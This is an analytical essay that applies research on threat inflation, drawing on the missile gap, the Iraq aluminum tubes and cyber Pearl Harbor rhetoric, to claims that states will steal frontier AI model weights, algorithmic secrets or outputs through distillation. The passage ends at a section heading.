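# Cyber threat inflation research and its lessons for claims about AI theft

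## What threat inflation means and what is claimed about stolen AI

Threat inflation is a term from political science for creating more concern about a danger than the available evidence supports. Scholars have used it mostly to study how governments argue for wars and weapons, but since the 1990s some have asked the same questions about hacking. Over that time, officials, journalists and security companies warned of crippled power grids and stolen secrets. Many of the predicted disasters never happened, but several real intrusions by states went further than skeptics had expected. Governments and researchers now warn that states, above all China, are stealing or will steal frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. The record of earlier cyber warnings offers ways to check these new ones.

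A standard definition of threat inflation comes from the political scientists Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a collection of essays on the Iraq war and the war on terrorism. *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) applied the definition to computer security, quoting it as an effort by elites to stir up concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". Brito and Watkins say that members of Congress, defense contractors, journalists, academics and intelligence officials may all do this, each with their own motives, so "elites" covers nearly anyone whose warnings reach the public. The definition is hard to apply because calling a threat inflated requires a disinterested estimate of its true size.

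### Judging a claim without knowing the true threat

Thrall and Cramer concede that many scholars, including some of their own contributors, find the definition imperfect. They also report an objection from realists, international relations scholars who explain what states do by power and uncertainty. Realists argue that leaders cannot know another state's intentions and always have incomplete intelligence, so leaders who err on the side of caution will regularly overestimate threats. An estimate that proves too high in hindsight, they add, was not necessarily unreasonable when it was made. On this view, most disputes about inflation are disagreements about how likely the worst case was, which nobody could have settled at the time.

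That is a fair warning against judging by outcomes, though taken strictly it would excuse almost any claim. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, found a way around part of the problem. Instead of comparing a claim with the real danger, Kaufmann looks for marks that ordinary caution does not leave:

- claims outside the range that disinterested experts would accept as plausible
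- worst-case answers to a whole string of factual questions that have little to do with one another
- double standards in weighing intelligence, so that alarming reports get an easier ride than reassuring ones
- circular logic, as when officials infer hidden weapons from a ruler's hostility and the hostility from the weapons.

A reader needs an outside estimate only for the plausibility test, and can often apply the others to the argument itself. Suppose someone holds that a rival state will certainly try to steal an AI model, that the company's defenses will certainly fail, that the thief will have all the computer chips it needs, and that the result will be a catastrophe. The evidence for each of these claims is largely separate, so an honest inquiry would usually find mixed answers. All four claims could still be true, because Kaufmann's tests assess the reasoning, not the danger. Someone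 who always gives the most comforting answer and demands proof only of bad news also fails the tests.

### Different events under one name

"Cyber threat" is a loose phrase. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), defines a cyberattack as a malicious attempt to get into a computer system, for example to steal or destroy information. This definition covers both stealing and destroying, which are very different events. Cyberwar, in the strict sense, means hacking to wreck or disable a system, or to coerce a victim by threatening to do so. Cyber espionage means breaking into computers to copy information, and it normally leaves the victim's machines running.

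Technology theft looks like espionage to the victim, since the intrusion may be identical. But the thief has more to do afterward. A spy gains something just by reading a negotiator's messages, while a thief who copies the design of a jet engine gains little until somebody builds the engine.

Grouping such events together can make a rare one seem more credible because another is common. Brito and Watkins describe how the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" linked the more likely threat of chemical and biological weapons to the unlikely but more serious threat of nuclear weapons. They object to the same reasoning in computer security, where people have cited cases of espionage as evidence of a coming attack on the electrical grid.

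### What a thief can take from an AI company

Talk of "stolen AI" invites this confusion too, because an AI company has at least three things worth taking.

A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A company that keeps its model closed holds the weights on systems it controls, so a thief has to hack in or work through an insider who already has access. RAND, an American research organization, identifies 38 distinct attack vectors in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars and note that a thief could remove its safeguards. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights.

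Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running AI models better or more cheaply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), includes ways of preparing training data, improving a model after its main training, and making it run faster. Such methods are valuable. According to the report, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The methods are also hard to protect because, unlike a model's weights, which are a file, they exist in code, documents, messages between colleagues and people's heads. Some run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and others fit into a few sentences. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies today's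 language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. They rated human spies and careless staff as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level of skill.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) describes how to copy a model this way by sending it a large number of inputs, recording the responses, and training a substitute on the pairs. The copier never touches the original parameters, and the substitute behaves similarly to the original but is not a duplicate. The copier may not even need to ask the questions, because it can buy conversations that other people have had with the model, as Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. The US government accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September 2026,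 according to The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026).

Only stealing the weights requires a break-in or an insider who takes them. Secrets can be stolen in a break-in, but an engineer can also reveal them in conversation, and distillation needs only the model's answers. A proven case of distillation is therefore very little evidence about whether anyone could copy the weights, since it didn't require getting past the defenses around them.

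### The four steps from attempt to harm

Someone who warns that a state will steal frontier AI and do damage with it is making several claims at once. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, an article for military officers who have to assess threats, separates an opponent's intent from its ability to act, the likely impact of the action, and the target's ability to respond. For theft, a similar breakdown gives a chain of four steps:

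expected harm = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt) × P(the thief can use what it took) × harm if used

P stands for probability. Expected harm is an average over possible outcomes, so a 10 percent chance of losing $50 billion counts as $5 billion. Each probability applies only if the earlier steps have happened, so the third is for a thief who already has the stolen goods.

An estimate of the harm from a theft should count only what the theft adds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask about an insight's "shelf life", which depends partly on how soon somebody else would have discovered it. A method that a rival would have found within weeks is worth little to steal. The harm from stolen weights is similarly limited by the models that anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones,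 at least on prominent benchmarks.

Which steps are in doubt depends on what is stolen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that stolen weights give a capability that the thief can deploy immediately, so for a state with enough hardware, most of the doubt is about whether it will attempt the theft and whether the break-in will succeed. A stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, though a thief without them might sell it to someone better equipped. A thief that can use the method may gain more from it than from any single model, because it improves every later model. With distillation, the answers are comparatively easy to get, and people mostly argue about how good the copy is and how much that matters.

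The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates of any real threat. A careful analyst considers the theft of one model's weights over the next few years and arrives at the middle column. A second analyst puts every entry 50% higher, and a third analyst puts every entry one-third lower.

| Step | Understated | Careful | Overstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(attempt) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
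| P(success given an attempt) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| P(the thief can use what it took) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Harm if used | $40 billion | $60 billion | $90 billion |
| Expected harm | $1.3 billion | $6.5 billion | $32.8 billion |

Four factors of 1.5 multiply to about 5, so the high total is about five times the careful one and the low total is about a fifth of it. The high and low totals therefore differ by a factor of more than 25, even though both analysts could defend each of their entries.

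Errors can also cancel out. An analyst who uses the high figures for attempt and success and the low figures for use and harm still gets $6.5 billion, so one exaggerated step does not show that the whole claim is inflated.

Leaving out a step distorts the estimate more than skewing it slightly. A speaker who describes only the harm has in effect set all three probabilities to 1, which here gives $60 billion, about nine times the careful figure. The opposite mistake is to conclude that no weights will be stolen because nobody has confirmed a theft, which sets one probability, and therefore the product, to zero. A probability can be understated by a larger factor than it can be overstated. For example, 0.3 can grow by a factor of 3.3 at most, but it can shrink without limit. Harm has no upper limit, so it is the easiest number to exaggerate.

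Multiplying probabilities along a long chain of steps can also mislead. Stigler cites John Mueller, who counted 20 steps that a terrorist group would have to complete to build a nuclear weapon from nothing, where failure or detection at any step ends the project. If each step had a 90 percent chance of working (another invented number), all 20 would succeed about 12 percent of the time. That reasoning is sound when every step is necessary and there are no second tries. RAND's 38 attack vectors, however, are alternatives, and a thief needs only one to work. If each had an invented 2 percent chance of working, independent of the rest, the chance that at least one works would be about 54 percent. P(success given an attempt) therefore has to describe a whole campaign against a company. An analyst who uses the probability for a single try will understate the danger, even if the calculation looks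 rigorous.

### Lies, honest errors and emphasis

A liar could have written the overstated column, but so could someone who sincerely misjudged four hard questions. Research on threat inflation covers both, even though the word "attempt" in Thrall and Cramer's definition suggests intent. The explanations they collect for the warnings about Iraq include political opportunism, sincere ideology, mental shortcuts and intelligence failure. Some of these are hard to tell apart even in principle, because people tend to believe what suits them, which psychologists call motivated bias. A leader can therefore look self-serving and be entirely sincere.

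Selective emphasis falls somewhere between lying and error. *Alarums and Excursions*, a chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of a skier on a beginners' slope in New Hampshire who is warned about avalanches with true stories of people buried in the Canadian Rockies. The stories are accurate, but the warning misleads because it leaves out how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire. In terms of the chain, the speaker has given the harm without the probability. Kaufmann quotes an unnamed Bush administration official who defended the case for the Iraq war by saying "We were not lying" and calling it "just a matter of emphasis".

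Scholars disagree about how much threat inflation is deliberate. The Cato chapter argues that national errors about threats come mainly from leaders purposely misleading the public. It says scholars are too quick to blame misperception, partly because it gives them something to correct and partly because the remedies it suggests threaten no important interest. Realists, as Thrall and Cramer present them, attribute most threat inflation to uncertainty. Direct evidence of motive is scarce because people who mislead on purpose rarely leave a record of it.

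Using 0.9 in place of 0.6 raises the product by half, regardless of who chose the number or why. The motive does affect the remedy, because better intelligence can correct an honest error but will do little about a figure that someone picked for effect. Selective emphasis is easier for outsiders to catch, because they need only check which of the four steps the speaker left out.

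## How governments inflated threats from the missile gap to Iraq

In 2002 and 2003 the American government persuaded most of the public that Iraq was an urgent danger. Four decades earlier, Americans had spent about four years worrying about a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles. In theory, an exaggerated threat should not last long in a democracy. Voters pay for wars and weapons, so they have good reason to distrust weak arguments for them, and they can rely on reporters, independent experts and opposition politicians to look for flaws. Political scientists call this the marketplace of ideas, and Kaufmann set out to explain why it did not stop the government from winning over the public on Iraq.

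### Why open debate may not correct an exaggeration

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), a study of great powers that expanded too far, among them imperial Germany and Japan, the political scientist Jack Snyder traced exaggerated threats to coalitions. In Snyder's account, few groups want a whole program of expansion. A navy wants ships, an industry wants protected markets, and each backs the other's demands in return for support for its own. The combined program costs more and makes more enemies than any member would have chosen alone. The coalition has to justify the program to the public, and exaggerated threats help it do that. Snyder expected democracies to do better because the people who bear the burden of expansion can vote. But Kaufmann points out that Snyder claimed only that democracies correct such errors quickly, not that they avoid them.

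The Cato Institute chapter on threat inflation argues that American power spreads the costs of an ambitious foreign policy so thinly that few people organize against it, while the benefits are concentrated in a few groups, which then play up threats.

Kaufmann's article describes how the Bush administration persuaded voters to accept its claims about Iraq, beginning with a change in the question under debate. Until 2002, Americans mostly debated whether their country could contain Iraq, meaning keep it from attacking its neighbors, and most experts thought it could. Officials asked instead whether Saddam Hussein might attack Americans directly or arm terrorists who would. Kaufmann takes the logic from the voting theorists Kenneth Arrow and William Riker. A minority that keeps losing on one question can win by raising another that splits the majority. For example, someone who thought containment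 would protect Kuwait could still support a war if they feared an attack on New York. This is easier than changing people's minds on the old question, because most of them have no settled view on the new one.

The White House also controlled the information. It alone has access to everything the American intelligence agencies know, and it can release an alarming assessment while keeping a reassuring one secret. Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's weapons programs until defecting in 1995, told UN inspectors that Iraq had lied to them and that it had destroyed its biological weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. Officials used the first statement but did not release the second.

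Even critics with better evidence had less authority than the government. Kaufmann cites a December 2002 poll in which Americans said they would trust the administration over international inspectors by 52 percent to 36. Critics also had to answer the government's claims one at a time, which left them little room to present their own account.

The press and the opposition did little to challenge the official claims. A study of two weeks of network television news in early 2003 counted 393 quoted sources on Iraq, more than half of them American officials. Only 4 percent were Americans expressing skepticism, and only half of those, about eight sources, belonged to an advocacy or expert organization. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002, and none of them questioned what officials said about Hussein's intentions or the nuclear program.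 Kaufmann lists the shock of the September 11 attacks as a final cause but is unsure whether the campaign would have succeeded without it.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence agencies had expected the first usable Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After Sputnik they moved the date up to 1958 or 1959, a reaction that Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, calls "somewhat panicked" in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. That December the CIA (1957) estimated that the Soviet Union would have up to 10 prototypes sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. According to Garthoff, the agencies projected as many as 500 missiles by mid-1961.

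The large round numbers were measures of Soviet capacity more than forecasts. The agencies' August 1958 estimate, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, has 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. In footnotes to both figures, the analysts explained that they had chosen the numbers arbitrarily, to measure how fast Soviet industry could produce and deploy missiles. They also wrote that they had no direct evidence of preparations to do so. Public debate then compared what the Soviet Union could build with what the United States planned to build, which the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* calls a comparison of apples and oranges. The defense secretary, Thomas Gates, did not give Congress an estimate of what the Soviet Union would probably do until January 1960.

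By then the agencies disagreed widely. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by the retired CIA analysts Bird and Bird, describes a 1960 estimate in which the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, the Army and Navy expected about 50, and the CIA was in between. There was little evidence for any of these figures beyond a few test flights and rough guesses about factory capacity. Each service knew that the estimates would affect its share of the defense budget. The Air Force, which had the most to gain from a large Soviet missile force, gave the highest number.

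Satellite photographs largely settled the matter in 1961, with help from Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gave a new estimate of 10 to 25 launchers, though the Air Force dissented with an estimate of about 50. Garthoff puts the true figure at four. RussianSpaceWeb, a site on the history of Soviet rocketry, also lists four launch pads at the operational base, or six including two at the test range.

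| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | Garthoff |
| August 1958 | 500, or by 1962 at the latest | State Department |
| August 1960, Air Force | about 200 | Bird and Bird |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | about 50 | Bird and Bird |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | State Department |
| September 1961, joint estimate | 10 to 25 | State Department |
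| Later count | 4 | Garthoff |

During the supposed gap, the United States never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association.

The Air Force, the Democrats and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, each had a separate reason to prefer the higher figures, so they had no need to coordinate. John F. Kennedy ran for president in 1960 on the charge that the Eisenhower administration had let the Soviet Union get ahead. The historian Christopher Preble argues in a book on Kennedy and the gap that Kennedy owed his victory largely to this issue and later kept the myth alive to justify a military buildup. Within months of taking office, Kennedy won two increases that together raised the defense budget by more than 15 percent. Khrushchev gained too, and boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He said privately that the number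 of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

None of this proves that Kennedy lied. The CIA's director briefed the candidates during the campaign on subjects that included Soviet missiles. Day suggests in *Of myths and missiles* that a historian could compare Kennedy's speeches from before and after the briefing. But Kennedy could point to official estimates that the agencies had not yet withdrawn.

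### The aluminum tubes

The campaign for war with Iraq, which Brito and Watkins later compared with warnings about cyberattacks, included a claim about Iraq's order for 120,000 tubes of high-strength aluminum. The tubes might have been casings for ordinary artillery or parts for centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate out the kind of uranium a bomb needs.

Kaufmann lists the evidence that the tubes were meant for artillery rockets. Iraq's centrifuge program had given up on the tubes' alloy before 1991. Their coating suited rockets but not centrifuges, and they matched parts that Iraq had been using for fifteen years. The order was also far too large for a centrifuge program. Analysts at the State and Energy Departments rejected the nuclear reading, but the intelligence agencies' joint estimate of October 2002 adopted it, so officials who cited the tubes had support from some analysts.

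Bush administration officials left the doubts about Iraq's aluminum tubes out of their public case for war. On September 8, 2002, the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said on CNN that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs", and Vice President Dick Cheney made the same case on NBC that day. In October, shortly before Congress voted on the war, the administration released part of the joint intelligence estimate but withheld forty caveats and dissents, including the State Department's conclusion that the tubes were not for nuclear use. Seventy-seven senators and 296 representatives voted to authorize force, and many of them gave the nuclear threat as a main reason.

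President George W. Bush repeated the claim in January 2003, as did Secretary of State Colin Powell at the United Nations in February. On March 7 the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had examined the tubes, reported that it was "highly unlikely" Iraq could use them in centrifuges. Nine days later, Cheney said the agency's director was wrong about Iraq's nuclear program. The invasion began that week. The government declassified the dissents in July.

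Even if the tubes had been for centrifuges, Iraq would have needed much more equipment to enrich uranium, and it would still have had to build a bomb. In terms of the four-step chain, officials presented disputed evidence of an attempt as though it showed that the attempt would succeed.

It is harder to say how many people the claim about the tubes persuaded. In a Fox News poll that began on the day of Rice's interview, 69 percent of Americans said Iraq already had nuclear weapons, so most of them must have believed it before hearing about the tubes. But support for an invasion rose from about 50 percent in August 2002 to 66 percent the following March.

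### Other explanations

Thrall and Cramer's volume compares four kinds of explanation for threat inflation: realism, domestic politics, psychology and constructivism. Snyder's and Kaufmann's arguments are about domestic politics. Realism, which attributes threat inflation to uncertainty, fits the missile gap better than Iraq. In 1957 the United States could not photograph most of the places where Soviet missiles might be, whereas in early 2003 inspectors were visiting the suspected Iraqi sites. Psychology helps explain the timing, since both scares followed a shock.

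Constructivists study the shared ideas that make people see a country as an enemy. A writer at Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, similarly argues that a case for war has to fit what the public already expects of an enemy, and finds this pattern in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. The 69 percent figure supports this, as does Mueller's (2018) observation in *Risk, Reaction, Elite Cues, and Perceived Threat in International Politics* that fear sells but not every attempt to sell it succeeds. Presidents always have more information and authority than their critics, so those advantages alone cannot explain why some campaigns work and others fail. Willingness to exaggerate cannot explain it either, if Freedman (2004) is right in *War in Iraq* that governments preparing the public for sacrifice have "a long tradition of overstatement".

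Better evidence can partly distinguish these explanations. Estimates should fall as the uncertainty clears if uncertainty caused the exaggeration, but if interests caused it, the people who benefit should keep their estimates high. Both happened in September 1961, when the joint estimate fell sharply but the Air Force's stayed at twice the top of the new range.

### Hindsight and the threats that analysts missed

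The estimate of 500 missiles looks absurd to anyone who knows that the actual number was four. But the analysts of 1957 knew that the missile had flown, and they could see almost nothing of what was happening inside the Soviet Union. Garthoff reports that they reasoned that an underestimate could end in defeat, while an overestimate would only buy too much insurance. They were not lying, though this may have been a poor way to make a forecast.

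Hindsight is also a problem for Kaufmann's account of Iraq. He wrote in 2004 that the errors did not come from mistakes by the intelligence agencies. Official inquiries published later that year and in 2005 found serious mistakes in the agencies' own work, so he probably attributed too much to manipulation. The case against the administration is strongest where it relies on information, such as the forty caveats, that officials already had when they chose what to release.

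Histories of threat inflation also seldom count underestimates. American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic test, which took place in August 1949. Garthoff gives more examples from the years of the missile gap. In 1960 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to deploy 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not most of the United States, and it eventually deployed 709. They expected about 700 medium bombers, and the Soviet Union built more than twice as many. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges that the agencies also tended to underestimate Soviet ICBMs in the later 1960s. Researchers cannot learn how often alarms are false from famous exaggerations alone. They would need a list of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out.

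A claim that experts underestimated a threat in the past can become part of an exaggerated case. In September 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld dismissed experts who thought Iraq was years from a bomb, saying that experts had given similar estimates before the 1991 war and had been "flat wrong". According to Kaufmann, the earlier estimates had been roughly right: inspectors later found that Iraq had been at least eighteen months, and probably four to five years, from having enough uranium for a weapon.

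I think the most serious objection is that threat inflation theorists rarely specify in advance what would show that a threat was not inflated.

A critic can call a warning manipulation if it wins over the public, or say that the marketplace of ideas worked if it doesn't. Kaufmann concedes that one case cannot show whether Iraq was exceptional, and asks for comparisons that include failed attempts at inflation and other kinds of government. Alarmists can be as hard to refute as their critics. When the Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long stretch in 1958 and 1959, the Air Force concluded that the missile worked and that deployment was under way. The CIA, Army and Navy correctly suspected technical trouble. The Air Force could have taken continued testing as a sign of progress too.

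### Signs that a reader can check

A useful sign of threat inflation should appear in false alarms but not in true ones. Soviet medium-range missiles are a good comparison for the two cases above because that threat was real and larger than the agencies forecast.

A speaker's gain from a warning is weak evidence that the threat is inflated. The Air Force benefited from high estimates of Soviet ICBMs, but it would have benefited just as much if they had been correct, and nearly every true warning benefits someone. A motive is a reason to get a second opinion from someone with a different interest, such as the Army or Navy in 1960.

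A more useful question is whether a number describes what an adversary could do or what it probably will do. The footnotes of August 1958 made clear that 500 was not a forecast. But the question doesn't help with the Iraqi aluminum tubes, where the dispute was over a fact. Also, what is possible sometimes happens later. The Air Force predicted up to 1,450 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1966, and Garthoff notes that the Soviet Union reached that number in 1971.

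Specialists disagreed during both false alarms, and those who doubted the alarming view were closer to the truth. Agreement is less informative, since the joint forecast for medium-range missiles was far too low. Governments can hide dissent from outsiders. Still, newspapers were reporting experts' doubts about the tubes by January 2003, and a reader could have noticed that officials never mentioned them.

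A reader can also compare earlier and later versions of a claim to see whether the wording became firmer without new evidence. This test works well for the claims about Iraq's aluminum tubes. Accurate warnings also become firmer, but the speaker can explain why. In the September 1961 estimate, for example, analysts kept roughly their earlier figure for medium-range missiles but expressed more confidence in it because they had firmly identified about 50 launch sites.

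The cases differ most clearly in what happened to the claim when better evidence arrived. In 1961, analysts used new intelligence to cut their estimate of Soviet ICBMs, and the same intelligence confirmed their estimate of medium-range missiles. In Iraq, inspectors had visited 141 sites by March 7, 2003, and found no sign of a revived nuclear program, yet officials attacked the inspectors and kept the claim. Someone who hears a new warning can ask the speaker in advance which finding would lead them to lower the estimate. A speaker who has no answer may still be right, but listeners have no way to check. Better evidence can also come too late to matter. By September 1961, when analysts cut the ICBM estimate, Kennedy had already won the election and secured the additional defense money.

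## Cyber Pearl Harbor and arguments from imagined disasters

Satellite photographs could show how many missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961, but they can't show whether hackers will one day black out American cities, so people who warn of such an attack have mostly had to describe it. Scholars use the term "cyber-doom rhetoric" for arguments that base policy on imagined cyber catastrophes. The best-known version compares the predicted attack to Japan's surprise raid on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

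### The phrase from 1991 to 2012

Winn Schwartau, a technology writer who was promoting a novel, coined the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991. That year an American scientific advisory board wrote that a future terrorist might do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb. No major attack had happened yet, but the board suspected that "our luck will soon run out". *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) quotes that line as typical of such warnings.

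By the mid-1990s the warnings had become more specific. The futurist Alvin Toffler quoted a former intelligence official who claimed to need only 20 people and $1 million to shut down America. In 1995 Ronald Gove, of the defense contractor Science Applications International, said that a patient person with a PC and a modem could do a lot of damage, according to Elon University's collection of old predictions. Skeptics were responding by 1998, when *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, called the government's evidence shaky and pointed out that the frightening scenarios were still hypothetical.

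Leon Panetta did the most to make the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" famous, first as CIA director and then as defense secretary. By October 2012 he had used it many times, including before Congress, according to *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense* (Garamone, 2012). That month, in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (Panetta, 2012), he told business executives in New York that a hostile state or extremist group could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities and shut down much of the power grid. He said several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, could amount to a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would "paralyze and shock the nation".

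### How a scenario takes the place of evidence

Panetta began with two real events. Attackers had flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic, and a virus called Shamoon had wrecked more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. He then claimed that intruders had entered some of the control systems that run American infrastructure and were building tools to cause destruction and death. The audience couldn't check this claim. He described the derailed trains and contaminated water last. Wiping an oil company's computers is very different from derailing a train, and Panetta offered no public evidence that anyone had progressed from one to the other. He ended by saying that this was "a pre-9/11 moment" and that Congress should therefore pass the Cybersecurity Act of 2012.

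Scenarios can help with planning. For example, a water company that imagines losing its computers may discover that nobody remembers how to run the pumps by hand. But an imagined attack shows only what would follow if the attack happened, which is the last step in the four-step chain, and listeners easily mistake it for a forecast. Adding disasters makes this mistake more likely because the story becomes easier to picture. It also makes the whole sequence less likely, since every event in it has to happen.

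Brito and Watkins searched two influential warnings of the period for evidence that an outsider could verify. One was a 2008 report in which a commission of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States was losing a hidden battle in cyberspace. As evidence, the commission cited some cases of espionage and "hundreds of thousands" of daily probes of the Defense Department's computers. Brito and Watkins compare probing a network, which even the most amateur hacker can do, to trying doorknobs to see whether they are unlocked. They also collected other officials' counts, which ranged so widely, from thousands of probes a day to 360 million, that the officials were almost certainly counting different things.

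The other warning was *Cyber War* (2010), a bestseller by Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on cybersecurity, and Robert Knake. They imagined an attack that takes fifteen minutes, kills several thousand Americans, blacks out the country and sends satellites spinning out of control. Most of the evidence that Brito and Watkins could check concerned denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with requests until it stops responding. Clarke and Knake themselves considered these attacks primitive. The book also linked two real blackouts to hacking. Official investigators found that no malicious software had contributed to the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada, and investigators in Brazil traced a 2007 blackout to soot on the insulators of power lines. Clarke and Knake relied on anonymous sources for the claim that China and others had planted destructive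 programs in the American grid.

Brito and Watkins did accept one case, Stuxnet, as proof of a real danger. The program, discovered in 2010, had damaged Iranian centrifuges, and anyone with the skill could examine its code. They added that a single case shows that such weapons are possible, but not how likely anyone is to use them on a power grid.

They also suspected a motive, arguing that a "cyber-industrial complex" was forming in which contractors sell the government protection from hackers and help create the demand for it. Gove's employer would fit that description, but a motive is no better evidence of exaggeration here than it was with the Air Force.

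### When nothing has happened yet

Clarke and Knake explained the missing evidence by suggesting that Russia was probably saving its best cyber weapons for a conflict with the United States and NATO. This makes their argument very hard to refute, because the absence of an attack fits it as well as an attack would.

However, if an attack would make the warning more believable, each year without one must make it a little less believable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 50 percent sure that some state is able and willing to launch a cyber Pearl Harbor, and thinks such a state would have a 10 percent chance of doing so in any given year. After twenty years without an attack, their confidence that such a state exists should have fallen to about 11 percent. If the yearly chance is only 1 percent, it should have fallen to about 45 percent. Two decades without an attack are therefore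 strong evidence against claims that one was imminent and weak evidence against claims that one was possible but rare.

Clarke and Knake could fairly answer that their forecast was about a war with NATO, which has not happened. The closest thing to a test is Russia's war in Ukraine. Hackers briefly disabled power grids and communications there, but Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) found none of the systemic collapse some had feared.

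Hansen and Nissenbaum explain why a warning without precedents can still persuade. They use securitization theory, which studies how speakers present a country or an economy as facing a threat to its survival. If the audience agrees, the government can take steps that normal rules would forbid. In American official documents, they found that speakers typically started with a failing computer network and moved on to the banks, the power supply and the armed forces. They call this hypersecuritization. During the Cold War, people who feared nuclear war could point to Hiroshima, but hacking had no such disaster, so speakers invoked Pearl Harbor. The missing precedent made them easy to accuse of exaggeration, but it also made ignoring them riskier, since nobody could prove that the disaster would never happen.

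Speed also matters in their account. An environmental disaster usually builds up slowly enough for people to debate it, but a cyber disaster would supposedly be over in minutes, so the debate has to end before it happens. Small mishaps, such as a computer virus or a stolen card number, also make it easier for the people who have experienced them to believe in a national collapse.

Hansen and Nissenbaum do not judge whether the danger is real. An earlier definition of hypersecuritization included the exaggeration of threats, but they removed that part because it assumes that someone knows the true threat. Their theory would therefore apply equally to accurate and exaggerated warnings of a national catastrophe.

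### Testing the scenarios against real disasters

In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2013, Lawson (2011) assumes for the sake of argument that hackers can destroy power, water and transport systems, and asks whether society would then fall apart. This question can be tested because other causes have destroyed such systems many times, and historians and sociologists have studied what people did next.

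In the 1920s, military theorists made nearly the same prediction about bombers. B. H. Liddell Hart thought that a modern state was so interdependent that a sudden attack from the air could paralyze it. When New York's power failed several times in the 1930s without much disorder, believers in air power argued that a deliberate attack would be different. Britain, Germany and Italy were all bombed in the Second World War, yet all three increased their electricity generation during it, and researchers who studied the bombed cities found little panic or looting. Even in Hiroshima, people restored power to some areas within a day of the atomic bomb, and employees of the city's 12 banks gathered in one branch and began making payments.

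People respond similarly to peacetime disasters. The 2003 blackout cut off 50 million people and cost between $4 billion and $10 billion, but New Yorkers directed traffic themselves. On September 11, 2001, nearly half a million people left Lower Manhattan in an evacuation that volunteers organized on the spot. Some people looted after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but far more helped one another.

Lawson's history is good evidence against predictions of panic and social collapse, but much weaker evidence against predictions of catastrophe. Hiroshima's bank employees went back to work in a city where tens of thousands of people had just died. A two-day blackout also doesn't show what a two-month blackout would do. Panetta predicted both a paralyzed nation and loss of life, and the history undermines only the prediction of paralysis.

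Lawson also shows that a false fear can do harm. Fear of German bombers was a major factor in Britain's decision not to confront Hitler sooner. In the American case, Lawson worries that talk of war and disaster pushes governments toward military responses and central control, when quick recovery depends more on repair crews and local organizations.

In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, Lawson and Middleton (2019) traced the analogy from 1991 until just before Russia's operations against the 2016 American presidential election. Its meaning hardly changed in those 25 years. It referred to hackers causing catastrophic physical damage by attacking infrastructure. Government officials did the most to spread it, often without evidence or a clear idea of who the attacker would be, and the news media repeated their claims uncritically. In a summary for C4ISRNET, a military technology news site, Lawson and Middleton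 argue that the fixation did harm because it kept the country focused on attacks on infrastructure when Russia targeted the election.

The harm is plausible, but they argue for it without measuring it. One of their own examples counts against their argument. Months before the Russian operations, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat, so at least the most senior American intelligence official was not fixated on it. Still, SolarWinds, one of the operations that later most alarmed Washington, was espionage and damaged no power plant.

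### Which side has held up

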